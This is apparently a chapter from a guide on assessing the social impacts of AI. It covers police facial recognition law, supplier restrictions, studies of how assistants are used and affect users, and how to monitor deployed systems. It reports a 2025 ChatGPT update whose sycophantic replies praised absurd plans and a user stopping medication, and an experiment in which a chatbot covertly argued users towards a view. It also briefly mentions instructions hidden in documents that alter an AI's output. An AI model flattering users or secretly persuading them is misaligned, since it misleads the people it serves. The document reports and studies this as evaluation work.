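The person who decides whether a deployment goes ahead must be able to refuse it, and should not be the one who needs the project to succeed. In this example, a reasonable decision might be to refuse the six-month installation but allow four single-day deployments facing the bus station, with a review before any more. The Metropolitan Police's policy requires refusal if a deployment is disproportionate, but the officer who decides works for the same force. Outsiders can check whether refusal is a real possibility by asking how many applications that officer has turned down, and why. If the officer has turned down none out of 200, either the applicants withdrew every weak proposal themselves or the approval step has little effect.

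### The EU's legal form

Article 27 of the EU AI Act makes a *fundamental rights impact assessment* a legal duty for public bodies, and for some private companies, before they first use most kinds of high-risk system. The duty does not apply yet. The deployer has to describe:

- the process in which it will use the system;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- the people and groups likely to be affected;
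- the specific risks of harm to them;
- the arrangements for human oversight;
- what it will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain.

The deployer then notifies a regulator of the results. The form is useful because it makes the deployer name the affected groups, whom an accuracy test can leave out. But it has no heading for less intrusive alternatives, and Article 27 doesn't specify when a deployer should decide against using a system, so a police force could complete all six items honestly and still point a camera at a mosque.

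Article 5 of the Act closes much of this gap for live facial recognition by police. It bans police from using the technology in public places except to search for certain victims and missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. A court or independent authority must approve each use, normally in advance, and the police may look only for specific people. A general watchlist of 15,000 would be very hard to fit within those limits.

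### Arrests, public support and the critics' case

British police defend live facial recognition mainly by citing its results. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports more than 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024, about a quarter of them for violence against women and girls, and more than 1,400 people charged or cautioned. It also says about 80% of Londoners support the technology. The force's commissioner, Mark Rowley, argued in AFP's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) that policing will fail if it can't keep pace with criminals. The force planned to put fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

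Arresting people wanted for rape or kidnap is a real benefit, and critics weaken their case by leaving it out. The total doesn't show how many of the 2,100 the police would soon have found anyway. Police use also has qualified public support. techUK's *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework* cites a government survey in which two in three people supported it, though many worried about misuse and false identification. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) says the government's research on public attitudes covered a nationally representative sample of 3,920 adults, which makes it much better evidence of opinion than the consultation. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) puts the consultation at 1,261 online replies and 588 emails, which the Home Office did not treat as representative.

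Critics agree that police facial recognition spread before Parliament had passed a law about it, but they disagree about the remedy. The lack of prior legislation is the central complaint of Big Brother Watch's *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026). Statewatch, in its *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework*, calls for a ban on facial recognition in most cases. Liberty, a human rights group, asked for a short list of permitted purposes, independent authorisation and a well-funded overseer, on the model of the EU's AI Act. Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026) describes a joint letter from digital rights groups on the minimum protections they would accept.

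Police and their critics are partly answering different questions. Police count what each deployment achieves, while many critics object to building a network that a future government could use against protesters. Police can't answer that objection with arrest totals, but it also doesn't show that a deployment in Croydon last winter harmed anyone. Both kinds of claim belong in an impact assessment, under separate headings.

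### The 2026 judgment

In April 2026 the High Court rejected a challenge to the Metropolitan Police's policy. The claimants were Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, and Shaun Thompson, a Black volunteer who works with young people affected by street violence. In February 2024 a camera near London Bridge had matched Thompson with his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers doubted the match but still questioned him, and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints. The force later agreed to pay him a settlement when he dropped the part of his claim that concerned its earlier policy.

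They argued that the policy left officers so much discretion over where to use live facial recognition that it lacked the "quality of law" that human rights law requires. A policy has that quality if the public can read it, can foresee its consequences to a reasonable degree and is protected against arbitrary decisions. They did not argue that live facial recognition is always unlawful.

Holgate and Farbey gave three main reasons for finding that the policy met this standard. The policy allows the technology to be used only at hotspots for crime or missing people, at major events and critical infrastructure, and where there is specific intelligence about a person. Its rules on why the technology is used, whom it is used to find and where it is used are linked, so that many of the people on a hotspot's watchlist must be wanted for the types of offence that made the place a hotspot. And every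 deployment must pass a proportionality test that includes the risk of deterring protest. The judges also held that the technology is less intrusive than bugging or DNA sampling, and that it had not changed enough since *Bridges* to need stricter rules.

The ruling is narrower than the headlines suggested. The claimants did not challenge proportionality, and the judges heard only a faint argument about race. They refused to admit a mathematician's reports on how much of London the policy lets police cover because these did not bear on a point of law, though an impact assessor would want them. The policy defines crime hotspots partly as places whose crime rate is in the top quarter for the local command area, so every command area will have some, however safe it is.

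One of the judges' remarks also conflicts with figures they cite. They reasoned that if a watchlist could be used to locate some people, adding others would intrude no further on the innocent. But in the laboratory test, the false match rate was ten times higher with a watchlist of 10,000 (one per 6,000 faces) than with a watchlist of 1,000 (one per 60,000).

Rowley responded that the question was no longer whether to use the technology but why anyone would choose not to. The judges had said they were not concerned with the technology's merits. Their ruling strongly supports the legal basis for using it, which is the first step of an impact assessment, and leaves the rest to the police and Parliament.

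### The law proposed in November 2026

On 4 November the government proposed a specific law for police and other public bodies. It would create an independent watchdog to check compliance and, in extreme cases, seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. Independent testers would have to check systems for bias by age, sex and race. A statutory code of practice would set standards for police, and a separate code would cover businesses, including shops.

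The law would also require police use to be "intelligence led and proportionate", so officers could use the cameras only where they believe wanted people could be present. This condition may rule out very few places. The Metropolitan Police's cameras raise about one alert per 1,500 faces, so officers could expect six or seven alerts at a site where 10,000 people pass. With a watchlist long enough to produce that many alerts, wanted people could be present on almost any busy street. Parliament could tighten this condition by limiting who goes on the list or by requiring evidence about particular people.

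William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, who would judge whether a technology is acceptable, and whether the watchdog would have enough money and expertise. He had also seen practice vary between police forces at recent deployments. The Police Reform Bill is to contain these rules, but as of 17 November the government had not put it before Parliament.

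Liberty had earlier welcomed the commitment to a dedicated law, but said that safeguards should have come before the cameras. The timing still matters because the government is also spending £11 million to triple the number of camera vans. A watchdog that starts work after the vans are in use will have to stop established practices, which is usually harder than refusing new ones. An injunction also comes after a force has broken the rules, whereas the independent authorisation Liberty wanted would be required before anyone is scanned.

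### What a supplier can know and forbid

Suppliers can also limit surveillance by refusing to sell a system or attaching conditions to its use. How well they can enforce those conditions depends on where the system runs.

| Product | What the supplier can usually see | How it can enforce a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Software on the police force's own servers | Licences, support requests, complaints in the press | Leave out a function, or refuse to renew |
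| Cloud storage and computing | Which services a customer uses, how much, and in which country | Switch services off |
| A model on the supplier's servers | Possibly requests and outputs, unless the contract or a secure network prevents it | Block some requests, monitor use, close the account |

Even a supplier that can read every request may not be able to tell whether a use is legitimate. A request to map the movements of 200 people could come from a murder inquiry or from an official tracking dissidents, and the supplier can't see whether there is a warrant. Suppliers can more easily enforce bans based on visible facts, such as the type of customer or the volume of data, than bans based on the customer's motives.

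### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025 the *Guardian*, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's surveillance agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's Azure cloud, mostly in the Netherlands. Sources in the unit said the recordings had helped it choose targets for air strikes in Gaza. The Israeli military said its work with companies followed legally supervised agreements and its operations complied with international law.

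Microsoft's terms forbid the use of its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. In May 2025 it said a review had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its products to harm people in Gaza, but added that it can't see how customers use software on their own servers. After the August report, it hired a law firm to investigate again. In September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting and had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The investigators relied on Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts and emails, and did not look at the customer's content.

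The ban had some effect, but only after journalists found what Microsoft's first review had missed. The *Guardian* reported that Unit 8200 moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August report, before Microsoft acted, and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. An Israeli official said the military had lost no operational capability. Microsoft kept its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity, and said in September that its review was continuing. A supplier can end its own part in surveillance by withdrawing its service, but a customer with a copy of the data and somewhere else to host it can continue.

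### Anthropic and the US defence department

Anthropic tried to set limits in advance. In early 2026 the US defence department wanted to use the company's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance within the United States and for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the law had not kept up with AI. US agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a model could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Anthropic accepted lawful foreign intelligence work, so its surveillance exception would not have protected people abroad.

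The department replied that it did not intend to carry out mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal, but that a private company should not decide what the military may lawfully do. When the talks failed, it designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that more often goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). Anthropic sued, claiming that the designation was retaliation for its public criticism. The government said the designation was based on a credible threat, but a federal judge in California appeared unconvinced at a hearing, according to Law360's *Judge Wary Of DOD Excuse For Anthropic Security Risk Label*.

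The department had relied on two procurement laws, and the courts reached opposite results. In August, the Californian court found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the supply chain risk designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation. Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reported that the court found "ample support" for it, that one judge dissented, and that Anthropic was considering its options. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the effect was to keep the company out of military contracts.

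The department is reasonably concerned about depending on a supplier that might withdraw its service during an operation. Voters can, at least in principle, remove a government but not a company's executives. Anthropic's argument is also reasonable, because "any lawful purpose" gives little protection where the law has gaps, and a company does not normally have to sell a product for a use it considers dangerous. Neither court ruling settles whether such surveillance would be acceptable, since the cases were about the label.

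A supplier's ban on a use is worth recording as a safeguard only if the contract includes it, the supplier could detect a breach, and the buyer could not easily move the work elsewhere. Microsoft's terms banned mass surveillance, but Microsoft could not detect a breach and the buyer could easily move the work. If a ban fails any of these conditions, protection has to come from the law and the deployer's power to refuse.

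## Finding out how general-purpose assistants are used and how they affect users

A council that gives its staff a chatbot has much less idea how it will be used than a police force buying a face search system. One employee might use it to shorten a letter, another to ask whether a child's bruises sound suspicious, and another to rehearse an argument with a spouse. These uses could cause very different harms, so the council needs to know which of them occur before it can decide what to test.

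Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, point out that teachers planning lessons use a model very differently from programmers, so an audit of overall performance may misrepresent a model that goes wrong only in certain tasks. Suppose an assistant gives harmful advice in 5% of conversations about medicines, and these make up 1% of its traffic. Across all conversations, that is one in 2,000, which may look acceptable if the results aren't broken down by topic.

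### Analysing conversations without reading them

The companies that run assistants have logs of what people type, but those logs are full of private details, and no team could read millions of messages a day. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe an early solution from Anthropic, in which language models do the reading. Suppose a user writes that her brother Tom in Leeds owes her £400, and asks how to raise it with him. Clio would process the conversation roughly as follows:

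1. **Summarise.** A model describes the request without the private details, for example as "help with asking a relative to repay a loan". Clio also records facts such as the language and the number of turns.
2. **Group.** Software converts each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions have similar numbers, and puts neighbours together. This request would join other disputes about family money.
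3. **Drop small groups.** Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from such systems, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of the cut-off.
4. **Label.** A model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, and another check removes groups whose summaries still contain private information.

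Clio then arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start at "personal advice" and work down to narrower topics. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, it reconstructed the categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Anthropic relaxes this privacy protection when it investigates misuse. It skips the small-group rule and the final check, and a few authorised employees can trace results to individual accounts. This helped it find a network of automated accounts asking for search-engine keywords, even though none of their conversations broke the rules on its own.

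The small-group rule also hides rare harms. A harm that occurs in one conversation in 100,000 would appear about ten times in a sample of a million, so a cut-off of 50 would delete it. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is unsuited to detecting rare events and can't prove that something never happens.

Log analysis also can't show what users do after a conversation, such as whether someone who asked if she could stop taking her blood pressure tablets did stop.

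### What people ask ChatGPT

For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues took one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and mid-2025 and used language models to classify the messages. Nearly 80% of conversations were about practical guidance, finding information or writing. Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% of the total in a year. Only 4.2% of messages were about programming, and 1.9% were about relationships and personal reflection.

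An earlier ranking, compiled from posts on sites such as Reddit, put therapy and companionship first. People are probably more likely to post about an unusual use than about rewording an email, so a council that relied on news stories and online forums would get its priorities wrong.

But a small share of messages can still be a large number, and it can involve a large share of users. ChatGPT was handling about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so 1.9% is about 50 million. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that 3.2% of the conversations it collected from ChatGPT users were about relationships or personal reflection, yet about 80% of those users had turned to AI for social purposes at some point.

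Chatterji and colleagues left out business accounts, deleted conversations, users who said they were under 18, and users who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages. Most of these exclusions have good privacy reasons, but they mean that the study can't show how teenagers use ChatGPT, or what people discussed in conversations they later deleted.

### How much people leave to agents

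If an assistant is an *agent*, which can take actions as well as answer questions, an assessor also needs to know how closely people supervise it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined this for Claude Code, a programming agent that edits files and runs commands. New users let it work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users.

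Anthropic interprets this to mean that people stop approving every step and instead watch for problems. That is plausible, but people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. A higher interruption rate also doesn't show that users catch dangerous actions. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

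The study also covered 998,481 individual actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic often couldn't tell whether an action was real or part of a test, so some of the financial trades, for example, may never have taken place.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. Sessions succeeded, with evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time when the user seemed to be a novice at the task and 28% to 33% of the time when the user was rated intermediate or better. The study couldn't determine whether anyone went on to use the code.

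Such findings go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that an automated check would review actions by default on several plans, instead of the user approving each one. In October the company said it would extend this to most Claude apps on those plans. Anthropic reports that the check caught more dangerous commands in testing than manual review did, so the change may well be an improvement. But an organisation whose assurance argument relies on a developer approving every command needs to check that its settings still require this.

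### When users hand over their judgement

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Clio to look for conversations that could weaken people's control over their own beliefs and choices. They distinguished three kinds of risk:

- *Reality distortion*, such as an assistant confirming a user's unfounded belief that relatives are spying on them.
- *Value judgement distortion*, where the user lets the assistant decide what is right or wrong.
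- *Action distortion*, where the user hands over personal decisions. In some conversations, people asked for the exact words to send to a romantic partner, used them, and came back for the next line 50 or more times.

Claude models rated 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for three kinds of risk. Reality distortion was the most common at the severe level, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least one moderate or severe risk, compared with under 1% of those about software.

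Some users seemed to have already been harmed. They had acted on a false belief that the assistant had confirmed, or regretted sending a message it had written ("it wasn't me"). Sharma and colleagues found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. They think these figures are probably too low, because most people who regret a message don't go back and tell the chatbot.

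The 0.076% could also be too high. If the rating model labelled one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would make up about two thirds of that figure. In the accuracy check, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels: none, mild, moderate and severe. A rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level on everything except the severe cases. The difference between topics is therefore better established than the exact rate.

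Users gave the risky conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. This is a problem for any developer that uses such ratings to judge how good a model is.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

*Sycophancy* is an assistant's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. Users posted replies in which the model praised absurd business plans and congratulated someone for stopping their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

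OpenAI reported in May 2025 that the update had generally done well in the company's standard tests before release. The company had also run an *A/B test*, giving the new version to a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. None of the checks required for release measured sycophancy.

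One of the changes trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed this had weakened the part of the model's training that kept sycophancy in check. The company also said it had not fully recognised how many people now asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, where flattery can do the most harm. Better knowledge of how people used the product would have given OpenAI a reason to test for sycophancy.

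The A/B test was unlikely to reveal the fault, because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like being told they are right. A more direct test is to describe the same quarrel twice, once from each side, and see whether the assistant agrees with both people. This takes minutes and needs no users. OpenAI said it would be prepared to block future releases over testers' concerns, even if the numbers looked good.

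Competition may not solve the problem either. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people. After three weeks with a sycophantic assistant, participants were almost as likely to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family, and were less satisfied with their real social lives. Given a choice of response styles, most people preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that companies have a commercial incentive to build such products, because revenue comes from users' attention, whether or not users benefit.

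### Whether chatbots make people lonelier

Logs might show that heavy users of a chatbot often mention being lonely. The chatbot could have made them lonely, lonely people could be more likely to use it, or something else, such as losing a job, could have caused both the loneliness and the heavy use. More logs would not show which explanation is right.

Even an experiment may not settle whether chatbot use makes people lonelier. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to different versions of ChatGPT and different kinds of conversation for four weeks. Those who spent more time with it each day ended up lonelier and socialised less. But participants chose how long to use it beyond the daily minimum of five minutes, so this result, like usage logs, doesn't show whether longer use caused the difference.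 The study also had no group without a chatbot.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) covers a longer period but is weaker evidence about causes. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. Relying more on AI companions predicted lower wellbeing and less contact with people. The study did not assign participants at random, and its results needed statistical adjustment for the 63% who dropped out.

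Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked 36 services in their browsers. Most participants mainly used AI for practical tasks. Loneliness fell by 0.1 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The two-week group also met more people face to face. Some asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help that they would otherwise have sought from AI. Their general wellbeing and emotional state did not change measurably.

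Two weeks after the experiment, the two-week group was still slightly less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.16 standard deviations. This result is uncertain because the groups dropped out at different rates. In the two-week group, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. Payment may explain the difference, as people could earn $80 for giving up AI for two weeks but only $5.71 for one day. If the people who left the one-day group were less lonely than those who stayed, the benefit would look larger than it was. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for the dropouts and got similar estimates, but no adjustment can fully correct for unknown reasons for leaving.

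Participants also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. This probably excluded the people who depend on it most, so the trial provides little evidence about them.

### Whether chatbots change political opinions

A company could quietly instruct its chatbot to push users towards a political view. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in survey experiments with 19,145 people that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign adverts. But participants in such experiments usually have to discuss the topic, whereas at home they might never raise it.

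Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They built a chatbot and let American voters use it for four weeks, then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of these groups also had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

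| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Uncertainty range for that shift | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |
| Words in the sentences naming the policy, per conversation | 54 | 212 |
| Time of measurement | End of the eight weeks | Straight after the conversation |

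The one-point shift is not distinguishable from zero, although the more sensitive measure in the first row suggests a small real effect. The overall effect is the share of people the arguments reached multiplied by the effect on those people. Covert persuasion reached about 51% of participants and moved them by 0.068 standard deviations, so its overall effect was 0.51 × 0.068, or about 0.035. If the covert arguments had worked as well as the open conversation, the overall effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18. Limited reach therefore roughly halved the effect, and the covert arguments were also about five times weaker than the open conversation on the people they reached.

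The covert effect may have been weak partly because it faded before it was measured. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while many people in the covert group had last seen the argument weeks before the final survey. Among those whose conversations had offered an opening for the argument within a day of that survey, the effect was 0.099 standard deviations. These people were not chosen at random, but the result suggests that the tenfold difference in the table overstates how much better open persuasion would work in the long run.

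In one respect, the trial probably made covert persuasion easier than it would be in practice. After five weeks only a third of the covert group had encountered the argument, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot, and 40% still never encountered it. But a company could train a model to be persuasive, which Velez and colleagues did not do, and participants knew they were in a study. Results might also differ for a subject that comes up more often.

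Even though the instruction was restrained, users in the covert group rated their chatbot as more biased than users of an ordinary chatbot rated theirs, and were less willing to recommend it. An outside auditor could also look for covert persuasion by sending a chatbot the same questions every week and checking whether the answers start to lean one way.

Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude from late September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and in about 0.01%, or roughly 25 conversations, users asked for a voting recommendation. Conversation logs like these show how rare such conversations are, but an experiment is needed to measure how much each one changes a person's mind.

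### What companies publish and what outsiders can test

Most large usage studies come from the companies that hold the data. Their employees choose which questions to ask, which accounts to exclude and which results to publish. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition gives companies a reason to keep usage data to themselves. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the finding that users prefer conversations that may weaken their judgement, but outsiders cannot know what it or its competitors have decided not to publish.

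Outsiders can't easily resolve even small discrepancies. *How people are using ChatGPT*, OpenAI's summary of its study, gives the sample as 1.5 million conversations instead of the paper's 1.1 million. The larger figure may refer to a second sample in the paper, of 1.58 million messages from about 130,000 users, but only OpenAI can rerun the analysis.

Researchers can avoid this dependence by recruiting their own users, as Zhao and colleagues did, or by building their own chatbot, as Velez and colleagues did. A council can also analyse its own staff's conversations if its contract gives it access to the logs. It should tell staff first, have a model sort a month of conversations by task, and hide any category with fewer than, say, ten people. If 2% of conversations are about children at risk, the council can block that use or write a separate assurance argument for it. Hiding small categories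 protects privacy but would also conceal a use confined to four social workers, so someone should also ask each team how it uses the assistant.

A 2025 review by Anka Reuel and colleagues, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, compared 186 reports that developers published at model release with 183 sources of evaluations done later. Developers' reporting on social impacts was sparse and often superficial, and it had declined over time for bias and environmental impact. Academics, nonprofits and other outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance between groups more thoroughly.

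Outsiders can't fill every gap, because only developers know where their training data came from, how they treat the people who moderate content, and what training costs. In interviews for the review, developers indicated that such disclosures were a low priority unless they helped to sell the product or a regulation required them. The review could include only what developers had published, so some may have done more testing than it suggests. The impacts named here don't include the effects of months of use on a person, and the evidence on those effects still comes from a handful of trials.

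If developers disclose more when it helps them sell, buyers have some influence. A council could require bidders to list the main uses found in their logs and provide test results for the riskiest ones, including results from a sycophancy test on the version they are selling.

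## Monitoring, reporting incidents and deciding when to stop

After a system is tested, the supplier may update the model, staff may find new uses for it, and different kinds of cases may arrive. *Drift* is a change over time in inputs, use or performance that makes earlier test results unreliable. An organisation therefore has to keep measuring the system while using it, and should decide in advance which results would make it stop using it.

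### What NIST found about monitoring

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) is a survey written for the US standards institute NIST, which published it as NIST AI 800-4. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops, held in April and May 2025 with more than 200 people from government, industry and universities, to sort monitoring into six categories. The measures below are examples for DischargeDraft, the fictional tool that drafts letters for patients leaving hospital.

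| Category | What it asks | A measure for DischargeDraft |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of randomly chosen drafts with a missing drug or wrong dose |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Share of requests that fail or take over a minute |
| Human factors | How do people and the system interact? | Share of planted errors that doctors correct before signing |
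| Security | Can people attack or misuse it? | Number of drafts altered by instructions hidden in a referral letter |
| Compliance | Does its use follow laws and rules? | Letters for children, which the hospital forbids |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Calls from family doctors to query a letter, per 1,000 letters |

Operational and compliance monitoring got the least attention in both the papers and the workshops. Operational monitoring may need less discussion, because software teams have tracked failed requests for decades. Compliance monitoring looks more like a real gap, because workshop participants said many organisations don't check whether people use their models in forbidden ways. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the papers, so practitioners may be facing problems that researchers have hardly studied.

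One of the main barriers to monitoring is the lack of correct answers to check outputs against. Tests come with these answers, but in daily use they may arrive late or never, or cost a lot to obtain. Logs are often scattered across several companies' computers. Participants found no trusted standard for what to monitor, and some did not know what anyone should do after noticing an anomaly. Monitoring also takes money and qualified staff, and competition gives companies a reason to use both elsewhere.

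NIST AI 800-4 covers only a system and the parts that interact with it directly, and leaves out social indicators, wider economic trends and the spread of AI models. The hospital could count calls from family doctors under this scheme, but it would not learn whether such tools were leading hospitals nationwide to employ fewer clerks.

### A monitoring plan for one hospital

For each letter, the hospital should log the date, the model version, the settings, the draft, the signed letter, who signed it and how long it was on the screen. The supplier holds some of this data, so the contract has to give the hospital access. If the share of drafts that doctors change falls from 30% to 15%, the hospital should find out whether the drafts have improved or the doctors are checking less.

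A pharmacist then checks 50 randomly chosen letters a week against the patients' records. The pharmacist should also check letters that are more likely to be wrong, such as those that doctors signed fastest and those for patients taking ten or more drugs. These extra reviews find more errors per hour, but the hospital has to count their results separately, or the overall error rate will look too high.

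A nurse from outside the project team should read every complaint, and every query from a family doctor, on the day it arrives, because the people who introduced the software may be too ready to dismiss complaints as early difficulties. Once a month, the nurse and the pharmacist should review the complaints, the random sample and the logs with the hospital's clinical safety officer.

Rao and colleagues list how often to monitor as an open question, including whether to check on a schedule or in response to events. The hospital needs both kinds of check, because some changes make earlier evidence out of date immediately.

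| Change | Example | Evidence that no longer holds | What to do first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | The developer replaces the model | Error rates for drafts | Rerun the fixed test cases, then review more letters for a month |
| Threshold | The software highlights fewer doubtful drugs | How many errors doctors catch | Repeat the test with planted errors |
| User group | Temporary doctors start signing letters | How well the people who sign catch errors | Test the new group |
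| Purpose | A ward gives the letters to patients as instructions | Nearly all of it, including which errors are harmful | Write a new hazard log and test again |

Operators can see some drift before anyone knows the right answers. If the average patient took six drugs in the tests and now takes nine, the tool is handling harder cases. That is a good reason to review more of its letters, though it doesn't prove that they have become worse.

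### How many cases it takes to notice a change

Suppose one signed letter in 1,000 contains a harmful error, and an update raises this to two. The hospital wants an alarm that goes off only 5% of the time if the error rate has not changed, and 80% of the time if it has doubled. Statisticians call this a one-sided 5% test with 80% power.

If the pharmacist reviews *n* letters, the expected number of harmful errors is 0.001*n* at the old rate and 0.002*n* at the new one. The actual number varies around the expected one with a standard deviation of roughly its square root. To limit false alarms to 5%, the alarm level has to be 1.645 standard deviations above the old expected number. To catch 80% of doublings, it has to be 0.842 standard deviations below the new one. Both conditions hold when:

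0.001*n* + 1.645 × √(0.001*n*) = 0.002*n* − 0.842 × √(0.002*n*)

Dividing both sides by √*n* gives √*n* ≈ 89.7, so *n* is about 8,000. The hospital would expect 8 harmful errors at the old rate and 16 at the new one, and would raise the alarm at 13. Because errors come in whole numbers, the chance of a false alarm is actually about 6%. Waiting for a 14th error would reduce that chance to 3%, but the alarm would then catch only 73% of doublings.

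Reviewing 8,000 letters at 50 a week takes about three years. In that time the hospital would send about 60,000 letters, and about 60 more patients than before would get a harmful one. Reviewing every letter would cut this to five months, but at six minutes per letter it would take 800 hours of work. A clinic that sends 2,000 letters a year would need four years even if it reviewed them all.

The calculation also assumes that the hospital knows the old rate exactly. If it has to measure both rates, it needs about 18,500 letters from before the update and as many from after it.

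A small deployer therefore can't promise to notice when a rare harm doubles, but it has some ways to notice related problems sooner:

- It can track a more common error. In the invented figures for DischargeDraft, 1.5% of drafts had a serious mistake before a doctor checked them. A rise to 3% would show up in about 525 letters, or 11 weeks. This would not reveal that doctors had become careless, so the hospital would still need to plant errors.
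- It can pool results. Twenty hospitals that each reviewed 50 letters a week would reach 8,000 in eight weeks. This works best for a faulty update that affects them all.
- It can settle for noticing bigger changes. A tenfold rise in harmful errors would show up in about 300 letters.

Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. If the hospital ran a separate 5% test on each month's letters, it would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. It should therefore set a stricter level for each check, or use a method designed for running totals. Vadlamani and colleagues argue for treating audits of deployed systems as a statistical problem, in which the auditor estimates the risk that a system has broken a stated limit.

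### What incident reports can show

An *incident* usually means that an AI system has contributed to harm, and a *hazard* usually means that it plausibly could. A letter that led a patient to take the wrong drug is an incident. If a family doctor corrected the letter in time, it is a hazard. The hospital should record both, because the second letter reveals the same fault even though nobody was hurt.

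Reports are a biased sample of what goes wrong. A harm is reported only if somebody notices it, connects it with the software, knows where to report it and takes the trouble to do so. Someone in Alvi Choudhury's position may not know that software was involved. Participants in NIST's workshops said that people who answer pop-up surveys tend to be unhappy, and that organisations have little incentive to report their own failures. Harm can also be spread so thinly over thousands of people that none of them notices it.

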